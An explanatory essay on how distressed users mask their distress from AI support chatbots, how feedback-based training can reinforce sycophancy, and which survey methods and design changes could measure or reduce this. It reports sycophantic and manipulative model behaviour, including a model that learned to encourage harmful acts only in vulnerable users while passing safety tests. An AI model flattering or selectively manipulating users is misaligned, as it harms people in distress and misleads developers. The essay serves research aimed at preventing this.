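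OpenAI's standard evaluations had found no serious problems, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions instead. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous."

This is the clearest case of user ratings contributing to a sycophantic model in a product that hundreds of millions of people used. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and gave its explanation as an early assessment. One change was to how the model used memory, which the company said sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. No one knows how many of the thumbs-ups were insincere.

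*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test at Meta. The researchers trained a model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply. Users did this for only about one message in a thousand, often as a friendly way to end a conversation. The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot, all rewarded for helpfulness and safety. They gave the predicted hearts no weight in the first version, some weight in the second and three times as much in the third. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

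| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | Baseline | About half as many | About half as many |

Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the high-weight version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. The high-weight version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the moderate version.

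The drop in follow-up questions matters most for people in distress. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that the day is going badly. The original chatbot sympathizes, asks whether the user would like to talk about it and ends with "What's on your mind?" The reply predicted to earn more hearts makes the same offer to talk, but adds that "tough times are temporary" and ends with a list of resources instead of a question. This is a milder version of the third step of the conversation loop, in which the chatbot encourages the user and stops asking, and here it was caused by training on hearts, which people use to say goodbye.

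Users can send a heart without claiming to feel better, though, and Han and colleagues didn't measure distress. Some users who sent hearts may have been comforted. A chatbot that asks fewer questions also gives people fewer chances to answer falsely, so training on hearts could reduce false reports while leaving more distress unnoticed.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to run an experiment that would be unethical with real people. They repeatedly trained models on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the therapy conversations, some of these users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

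When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to identify those users from clues in their descriptions and encourage them, while behaving well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed.

Something similar could happen with masking if only a minority of users do it. Suppose one user in 20 says "better" whenever the chatbot is kind. Average scores would hardly change, but a model that could recognize these users from their apologies and thanks would earn more reward by reassuring them and probing everyone else. The users least likely to complain would then get the least useful help. This is speculation based on an experiment in which the simulated users rewarded encouragement but did not hide how they felt.

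### Simulated users who feel better too easily

Developers who don't want to experiment on distressed people can train models on simulated ones, and some use the simulated person's mood as the reward. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model at Tencent this way. After each reply, a second model playing the user estimated the simulated person's emotional reaction and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward for the whole conversation. After training, the model's average score on a test with similar simulated users rose from 13.3 to 79.2.

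Masking can't occur in this setup, because the reward comes from the simulated user's internal score and not from what it tells the chatbot. But the score doesn't measure a real person's distress. The Tencent team cites evidence that such scores agree with an established questionnaire about relationship quality, which gives some support for using them to measure empathy, but a good relationship isn't the same as relief.

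Training on the score could also produce empty reassurance. Versions of the model that didn't write out their reasoning before replying tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you," yet the score of one of them still rose from 13.3 to 61.7. Versions that reasoned first gave replies that fitted the situation better and scored higher, so in this case the reward favored the less generic style.

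Rewarding a model for each reply may be riskier than rewarding it for the outcome of the conversation. *EIBench* (2026) describes a method that adds a reward whenever a reply makes the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, however the conversation ends. This helps the developer see which replies worked, but it would also penalize a question that upsets someone briefly and helps them later, unless the reward for the final outcome made up for it.

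Simulated users are often too easy to help. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) found that highly cooperative simulated clients inflate the scores of chatbots that offer only superficial empathy. *PSI-Bench* (2026) warns that simulated patients with depression can improve rapidly, making a counseling model look better than it is. *PatientAct* (2026) lists two signs of an artificial client in its instructions for raters: core problems are resolved in one session, or the session moves neatly from problem to insight to plan.

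*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how developers train models to be helpful assistants, which leaves them cooperative even when told to play a user. The researchers showed models 735 real conversations, one turn at a time, and asked when the user would give up. GPT 5.4 predicted that the user would give up in only 26% of them. Even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right moment in just 10.7%. Changing a smaller model's internal activity to make it more "user-like" led it to predict that more users would quit, but barely improved its predictions of when.

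To a developer, an over-cooperative simulated client looks like a masking user, because both say they feel better after ineffective help. Making simulated clients more resistant is a reasonable fix for their over-cooperation, but it may do little about masking. A chatbot can learn to respond to a resistant client's arguments, but a masking user agrees with everything, and short answers may be the only sign that the help has failed.

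### How much the two could add to each other

A small model shows how masking and sycophancy could build on each other. Let m be the share of unhelped users who say they feel better, and s the share of replies that are sycophantic. (Unlike the m in the earlier formulas, this one is a share of people rather than a number of points.) Each depends partly on the other:

m = a + b·s

s = c + d·m

Here a is the masking that would occur with no sycophancy at all, and b is how strongly masking responds to sycophancy. In the same way, c is the sycophancy that would exist without any masking, and d is how strongly sycophancy responds to masking. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

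m = a + b·(c + d·m)

m = (a + b·c) / (1 − b·d)

Masking settles at this level as long as b·d is below 1. Take a = 0.1, b = 0.5, c = 0.2 and d = 0.6. If sycophancy didn't respond to masking (d = 0), masking would be 0.20. With the feedback it is about 0.29:

(0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29

Sycophancy also rises, from 0.20 to about 0.37. Most of the increase comes early. If masking starts at 0.20, it rises to 0.26 after one round, 0.278 after two, and 0.283 after three, because each increase is only 30% as large as the one before.

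These numbers are illustrative. No one has measured b or d for people in distress, and the real relationships are unlikely to be straight lines.

In this model, a runaway loop seems unlikely. Neither m nor s can exceed 1, so if both relationships are linear from 0 to 1, a + b and c + d can't exceed 1 either. That keeps b·d below 1 unless a and c are both zero, so the loop would make masking worse and then level off. Runaway growth would need a range in which a small increase in flattery produced a large increase in masking, and vice versa.

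No study seems to have observed the whole loop. Doing so would require measuring users' true distress, showing that some of their reports were false, training a model on those reports, and then checking whether masking had increased. Han and colleagues came closest with real people, since they trained on users' reactions and then counted new ones, but they didn't know how the users felt. Williams and colleagues repeated the training several times, but with simulated users.

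Training on what users and raters like can make a model more agreeable, at least under some conditions. There is less evidence that a more agreeable model leads people to hide more distress. That claim is mostly inferred from people's politeness toward other people and older computers.

### What would weaken the loop

Irritation at flattery could weaken this reinforcement. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained about how obsequious the new GPT-4o was, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. If flattery annoys people enough that they stop being polite, b gets smaller. In the model, halving b lowers masking from 0.29 to 0.18, while halving d lowers it only to 0.24. Halving b has the larger effect because b also determines how much masking the ordinary level of sycophancy causes.

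But people have to notice the flattery before they can object to it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective," "fair" or "honest." Users who do notice may not tell the chatbot, and an annoyed user may also say "better" just to end the conversation. People complained about GPT-4o in public, after users in OpenAI's own test had seemed pleased with it.

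Mixing user reactions with other training signals also helps, up to a point. With a moderate weight on hearts, Han and colleagues saw none of the repeated goodbyes, and helpfulness fell only slightly, but the model still asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, is more skeptical. A comment quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* shows Lowe calling "including thumbs up data at all" risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

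Williams and colleagues had less success with similar remedies. Mixing in safety data did little to stop harmful replies in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could have given developers false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler manipulation. Such a filter would have even more trouble with masking, because a kind reply followed by "thanks, I feel better" contains nothing obviously harmful.

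Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep training from making the model more sycophantic. The penalty works if the developer can tell which of the user's statements are false, as with a wrong sum. But a developer can't easily tell whether a user who says "I feel better" is telling the truth, so they would have to penalize the chatbot for believing anyone who says it, including users who really do feel better.

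Changes to memory could weaken the link between one conversation and the next. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* suggests giving users more control over how a model uses what it knows about them, and having models flag their own overly agreeable replies. A memory note that reads "said he felt better on Tuesday" would also leave more room for doubt than "improving."

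The most direct remedy is to reward something other than what users tell the chatbot. If a developer measured outcomes independently and perfectly, the probing style would win 50 to 35. An imperfect measure could be enough. Suppose researchers unconnected to the chatbot call users a week later, and 20% of those who weren't helped still say they were, whichever style they had. The probing style would still win, 60 to 48.

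Some measures that avoid asking about mood still aren't independent in this sense. Return visits, for example, are behavior rather than a polite answer, but Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. A developer who rewards return visits could therefore favor the same flattery.

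## Estimating and reducing masked distress

A developer who wants to stop rewarding false reports of improvement first has to find out how common they are. Researchers can't check how people say they feel against a record, as they can when people say they voted, but they can change how they ask and see whether the answers change.

One way to estimate masked distress is to vary who asks about symptoms. Suppose 400 people fill in the PHQ-9 and then use the same AI support system for four weeks. Researchers then randomly choose 200 of them to answer the questionnaire again when the chatbot asks. The other 200 answer it on an anonymous form from a university with no visible connection to the chatbot. The average score falls by 5.0 points in the chatbot group and by 3.2 points in the university group.

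Both groups had the same help, and only chance separated them, so their true improvement should be about the same. The gap comes from how they answered:

5.0 − 3.2 = masking with the chatbot − masking on the form = 1.8

If the changes in people's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the gap is 5 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.8, so people probably mask more distress with the chatbot, but the extra masking could be less than one point or nearly three. To detect a gap of one point reliably, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group.

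Because the form is anonymous, the researchers can't match anyone's last score to their first, but they don't need to, since random assignment makes the groups' starting averages about equal. Missing answers are a bigger problem. If only 120 of the 200 people return the form, and the other 80 really improved by 5 points on average, the gap shrinks from 1.8 to 1.1. People may also answer a form differently from a chat for reasons unrelated to masking. Having a third group fill in the same form inside the app would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of who is asking.

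### Masking that doesn't depend on the asker

The gap of 1.8 points does not include any masking that is the same in both groups. If everyone also takes one point off their score wherever they answer, because they have convinced themselves that they are better, the true fall is 2.2 points and the chatbot's figure is 2.8 points too high.

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people distort survey answers, distinguishes three motives. People may fear practical consequences, worry about what others will think, or want to keep a good image of themselves. An anonymous form can weaken the first two if people trust it, but it does nothing about the third. Stressing anonymity too much can also backfire by suggesting that the question is dangerous.

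A voting experiment described in the review shows that comparing answers given to different askers can miss much of the misreporting. During a 2019 local election, researchers randomly assigned people to a phone interview or a web survey. Overreporting of voting was 4.2% by phone and 2.8% on the web. Comparing the two methods alone would have revealed the difference of 1.4 percentage points, but not the 2.8% overreporting that remained on the web.

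The closest experiment on psychological help involved human therapists. *The influence of demand characteristics and social desirability on clients' ratings* (2013) randomly assigned 102 clients to three groups to rate their relationship with their therapist. One group did so in front of the therapist and discussed the rating immediately, another did so alone and discussed it at the next session, and the third did so alone, knowing that the therapist would not see it. The ratings did not differ significantly between groups. This is some evidence against a large politeness effect, but with about 34 clients per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more. It also covered only the first three sessions, and clients rated the relationship rather than their own distress.

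### Letting people admit masking without saying so

Some users who told the chatbot they felt better than they did would hide this if researchers asked them directly. A list experiment lets them report it without admitting it outright. One random group sees a few harmless statements, such as "I have a pet" and "I changed phones this year," and reports only how many are true. A second group sees the same statements plus "I told the assistant I felt better than I did."

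If the first group's average is 1.20 and the second group's is 1.45, the extra statement accounts for the difference of 0.25, which implies that 25% of users have masked distress. A user who answers "two" doesn't reveal which two statements apply to them, but a user who gives the highest possible number reveals that every statement does. Researchers therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people would agree with all of them.

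A list experiment is less precise than a direct question because the harmless statements add noise and only half the people see the sensitive one. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) calculated in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that a typical list experiment is about 14 times as variable as a direct question put to the same number of people. With 200 people in each group, their formula gives an interval of roughly 7% to 43% around the 25% estimate. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on one of them, would narrow it to about 12% to 38%.

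A direct question can be a better choice than a list experiment even if some people lie. According to *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 people gives a more accurate estimate only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 percentage points. The threshold is 3.9 points with 2,000 people and, by the same formula, would be about 9 points with 400. In the research that Blair and colleagues pooled, much of it on political subjects, the bias in direct questions was usually under 10 points.

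List experiments also assume that the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and that people count honestly and correctly. Tsuchiya and Hirai (2010), in *Elaborate Item Count Questioning*, investigated why people report too few items when they give only a total. If one in ten people in the second group counted one statement too few, the group's average would fall to 1.35 and the estimate would fall from 25% to 15%.

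List experiments have a mixed record. *Unraveling honest responding*, a systematic review, found that they reduced bias in 52% of experiments. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against the truth about each respondent, and in both, the lists were less accurate than direct questions. In one of them, on tax evasion by Ugandan firms, about 18% of the reports of evasion from the list experiment were false, compared with 5% from direct questions. The researchers blamed the complexity of the task, which tired or distressed users might find just as confusing.

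Another method, randomized response, uses a private coin flip to hide people's answers. People who get heads answer truthfully, and people who get tails say "yes" whatever the truth is. In an experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, more than 79% of participants said they understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them completely anonymous.

Even a perfect list experiment would estimate only how many users mask their distress, not how much they hide. If 25% of users masked and the average across all users was 1.8 points, those who masked would have to hide an average of 7.2 points each, which seems too much. More likely, many other users understate their distress slightly without considering their answers false. The list experiment would miss these users, but the comparison between askers would include them.

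### Pushing the answers in both directions

Researchers can tell participants what result they hope for, instead of trying to hide it, and see how far people go along. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) proposed this method in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* and tried it in online experiments with about 19,000 participants. They told some participants that they expected people shown these instructions to give more money, work harder or take more risks than they normally would, and told others that they expected less.

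For an AI support system, one random group might read that the researchers expect people who see this message to report more improvement than usual. Another group would read that they expect less. Suppose the average reported falls are 5.4 and 4.6 points. If the method works, the fall that people would report without any pressure lies between those two figures:

a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺

Here a⁻ is the average after the message asking for less, a⁺ is the average after the message asking for more, and a is the answer without pressure. The method can also put limits on a treatment's benefit. If the same messages give a reported fall of 2.7 to 3.3 points in a waitlist group, compared with 4.6 to 5.4 in the chatbot group, the chatbot's advantage is at least 4.6 − 3.3 = 1.3 points and at most 5.4 − 2.7 = 2.7 points.

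In the original experiments, the two groups' answers differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. A stronger message, which said participants would "do us a favor" by doing more or less, produced a difference of 0.6. On the PHQ-9, assuming a standard deviation of 5 points, these differences would be about 0.65 and 3 points. But the tasks were mostly games and decisions about money, and none involved distress.

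The method assumes that people go along with the message, though it still works if a few defy it. It also assumes that the message is at least as strong as the cues people already have, and this assumption might fail for a chatbot. If the chatbot has spent a month cheering whenever users say they feel better, one sentence from a researcher may not outweigh that. If an anonymous form then showed a fall of 3.2 points, as in the first example, while the messages gave a range of 4.6 to 5.4, at least one of the two methods would be wrong. The model behind the method also describes people trying to please a researcher, so it doesn't cover a user who says "better" to avoid another breathing exercise.

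The stronger message would be a bad idea with people in distress. Telling someone with suicidal thoughts that she would do the researchers a favor by reporting fewer symptoms gives her a reason to hide them.

### Asking later, asking other people and watching what users do

Researchers can also look for evidence outside the conversation. Each kind has its own weak point:

| Measure | What it assumes | How it can fail |
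|---|---|---|
| A later survey that seems unrelated | People don't connect it with the chatbot | Some people make the connection, and others don't reply |
| An interview with a clinician | People are more open with the clinician, who doesn't know who used the chatbot | People hide the same things from both |
| A rating by a relative or friend | The distress shows at home | People often hide distress from their families |
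| Sleep, activity or attendance | Behavior changes when distress does | A new baby or a new job also changes it |
| The wording of messages | Tone reflects mood | People change the subject, or always write briefly |

Asking users again a week later removes some reasons to mask. They no longer have to say "better" to end the conversation, and they may feel less need to be polite. But their mood may also have changed. If a woman says she feels better one Monday and bad the next, she may have masked the first time, or she may have quarreled with her sister in between. To distinguish masking from a change in mood, researchers would have to contact everyone after a week and randomly assign either the chatbot or someone else to ask how they feel.

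Bursztyn and colleagues recommend "obfuscated follow-ups," in which researchers contact participants again for what looks like a separate study. This could work well in a chatbot trial, though it means misleading people who came for help. An invitation that mentions mental health could also reveal to others in the household that the participant had used such an app.

Clinicians' ratings provide some evidence that patients in trials of human help don't greatly exaggerate their improvement. In 91 randomized trials of psychotherapy for depression that used both kinds of rating, the average benefit was 0.75 standard deviations by patients' own ratings and 0.87 by clinicians'. The clinicians' figure was still 0.10 higher than the patients' when clinicians didn't know who had received therapy. If patients had been exaggerating their improvement much more than clinicians could see, their own ratings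 should have shown the larger benefit.

Clinicians learn about symptoms mainly by asking, so a patient who hides distress on a questionnaire may also hide it from the clinician. Patients and clinicians can also disagree even when no one is masking. *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* (2025) notes that the two ratings often correlate only moderately, and that studies in adults have found closer agreement over time. Someone who compared only the changes in the two ratings could mistake this growing agreement for a change in masking.

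A relative might notice that someone has stopped eating or no longer leaves the house, but can't see everything that person feels. Relatives also have their own hopes, and a husband who suggested the app might want it to work as much as its developer does.

Users' behavior can reveal distress that their polite answers hide, but it can be ambiguous. If a user returns three nights in a row with the same problem after saying each time that she felt better, that is a useful sign that something is wrong. But she may have felt better for an hour each night and answered truthfully all three times.

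To train software to detect distress in people's messages, developers need examples in which they already know how the person felt. If they rely on PHQ-9 scores for this, the software learns to predict what people report, even when they are masking distress. It could then agree closely with the questionnaire but miss distress in the same people who hid it there.

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020) asked about 600 gamers for their opinions of two game trailers. Half answered a chatbot that asked follow-up questions, and half filled in a web form. The answers to the chatbot were more informative, specific and clear. Such answers would give software more information for estimating distress, but detailed answers aren't necessarily honest. Xiao and colleagues also cite evidence that the opinions people give to an artificial agent lean positive. Their chatbot predates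 today's language models.

### Why most flagged users would be telling the truth

These methods estimate masking across a group. If a chatbot tried to identify which users are masking so that it could help them, most of the people it picked out would not be masking, even with a fairly good detector.

Suppose 15% of users who say "better" are masking. A detector catches 70% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 such users:

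| | Masking | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 105 | 170 | 275 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 680 | 725 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 275 flagged users, 105 (38%) are masking, and the rest really do feel better. A flagged user is still more than twice as likely to be masking as the average user. But honest users are so much more common that even the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the users who are masking. If only 5% of users were masking, 16% of the flags would be right. With 15% masking, the detector would have to flag fewer than about 12% of honest users for most of its flags to be correct.

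The same detector can be more useful for a whole group. If researchers know its error rates, they can work backward from the share of users it flags:

share masking = (0.275 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.15

This gives the right answer without accusing anyone, but it is sensitive to mistakes about the error rates. If the detector flags 25% of honest users and the researchers think it flags 20%, they will estimate that 23.5% of users are masking. To measure the error rates, they would need a group whose masking they already knew about, and people who later admit to masking may not be typical.

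For every masking user it flags, the detector also flags about 1.6 honest ones, so acting on a flag is worthwhile only if the action's average benefit to a masking user is more than 1.6 times its average harm to an honest one. Gently asking "Is anything still on your mind?" could easily meet that threshold, because it takes an honest user only a few seconds. Calling a user's parents usually wouldn't, unless there were other signs that the user was in serious danger.

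### What disbelief costs

Being doubted is unpleasant, especially for someone who has just had some relief. A man who says he feels better and is asked "Are you sure?" may start to wonder whether he is. If he came to the chatbot because people in his life doubt what he says, the question will be worse for him than for most users.

Doubting users who say they feel better could also increase masking. If "better" no longer ends the conversation, users who want to leave have to sound more convincing, so they might write "I feel so much better, thank you!!" instead. The detector would have less evidence of distress, and the company's records would show happier users. Users who really were fine would also have to prove it.

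Some people confide in chatbots because they feel that no one is watching. If they learn that the company analyzes their sleep or tone of voice to check whether they are telling the truth, they may say less about everything, even if nobody challenges their answers. No study seems to have tested this with an AI support system. The young adults in Germany who expected someone to review their answers didn't become noticeably more guarded, but the researchers had told them about the review, and it didn't involve software that looked for signs of dishonesty.

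There is a good case for taking users at their word. They usually know more about how they feel than any software does, and they are entitled to keep some of that private. "I'm better, thanks" can also be a way to decline more help. A person who says it to a neighbor doesn't expect to be questioned further, even if both know it isn't quite true.

The case for anonymity is weakest when someone's life may be at risk. *Examining the effects of response monitoring instructions on endorsements of suicidal ideation* (2024) points out that researchers who know their participants' identities commonly check answers about suicidal thoughts and follow up with people at high risk. Researchers can't follow up in a fully anonymous survey, so the form that gives the best estimate of masking also removes a way to reach someone who admits to being in danger. They could limit that loss by sending the anonymous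 form to only a sample of users and listing sources of help on every copy.

A chatbot can let users stop when they say they feel better, without the company counting that as proof that the help worked. Researchers can use other evidence for their estimates. The chatbot could also end every conversation with the same offer, such as a next-day check-in or a helpline number. This would reach some users who are masking distress without anyone having to identify them.

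### Making "no" easier to say

It may be better to remove people's reasons for masking than to try to detect it. Blair and colleagues argue that a sensitive question produces biased answers only when four conditions all hold. The person has someone in mind while answering (possibly herself), thinks that someone could learn the answer, thinks they would prefer a particular answer, and expects something bad to happen if she gives a different one. Removing any one of these conditions should help, and each motive for masking suggests a way to do it.

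If users are being polite to the chatbot, someone else should ask how they feel. The evidence that this produces more candid answers is mixed. Students in the 1990s rated a computer tutor lower when they answered on a second computer than when the tutor's own computer asked, but Heyselaar repeated the experiment and did not find the effect. Therapy clients rated their therapists about the same whether or not the therapist was present. Nobody seems to have tested whether a separate asker changes how much distress users of present-day chatbots report. Users would also have to believe that the asker is separate, and a survey bot with a new name inside the same app may not convince those who assume that everything they type goes to the same place.

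Users shouldn't have to say how they feel before they can leave. The app could show a "stop here" button throughout the conversation, end the conversation as soon as the user presses it, and only then ask how she feels, with the option to skip the question. This should remove the incentive to claim improvement in order to leave, but it is untested. More users would also leave the question unanswered, and the developer would have to record those answers as missing instead of assuming that the users were satisfied.

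The chatbot could word its question so that "no change" seems like an ordinary answer: "Some people feel better after this exercise, some feel the same and some feel worse. How about you?" Researchers have tested this kind of wording on other subjects. *Unraveling honest responding* found that face-saving wording seemed to work better than list experiments. Bursztyn and colleagues are less convinced. In the research they review, face-saving answer options made people's reports of voting modestly more accurate. But an online survey about four sensitive subjects, including the use of antidepressants, found no consistent benefit from forgiving wording.

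Such wording can also lead users to report less improvement than they feel. If the chatbot stresses that the exercise often fails, some users may take that as the expected answer. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend introductions of fewer than 25 words, without moral language. The example above has 18, including the question, and mentions all three outcomes. The answer buttons should also offer all three.

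A support chatbot should not display disappointment, because users who feel responsible for it need to see that bad news doesn't hurt it. "Oh no, I'm so sorry I let you down" would teach them to be more careful next time. A delighted reply to good news may have the same effect less obviously, because users will notice its absence when the news is bad. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025) told a survey chatbot built on GPT-4o to acknowledge answers neutrally. They also note that encouragement from an interviewer can signal approval or disapproval. But they compared four kinds of follow-up question with 64 people and did not test a neutral chatbot against an expressive one, so the effect on masking is unknown.

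A neutral reply can still be warm. "That sounds like a hard night" expresses sympathy for the user's distress without mentioning the chatbot's success, and it would work equally well whether or not an exercise had helped.

Developers can avoid offering badges, streaks or congratulations that users can get only by reporting improvement. In training, they can avoid treating a user saying they feel better at the end of a conversation as a sign of a good reply, since the model could learn to elicit those words instead of helping. Developers can do both without knowing who is masking, but whether either would reduce masking is untested.

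Another untested change would be to let users thank the chatbot separately from rating their mood. If the app first lets a user say that the chatbot was kind, she may feel freer to report that she still feels awful. Or she may feel that she should be consistent and say that she feels better. Randomizing the order of the two questions would test this.

A developer could easily misread the results of any of these changes. Suppose 60% of users say "better" after a breathing exercise, and half of them are masking distress. The developer adds a "stop here" button and a "no change" option, and the share saying "better" falls to 35%. The exercise helps as many people as before and the answers are far more accurate, but the new version looks much worse because the app usually measures success by how many users report improvement.
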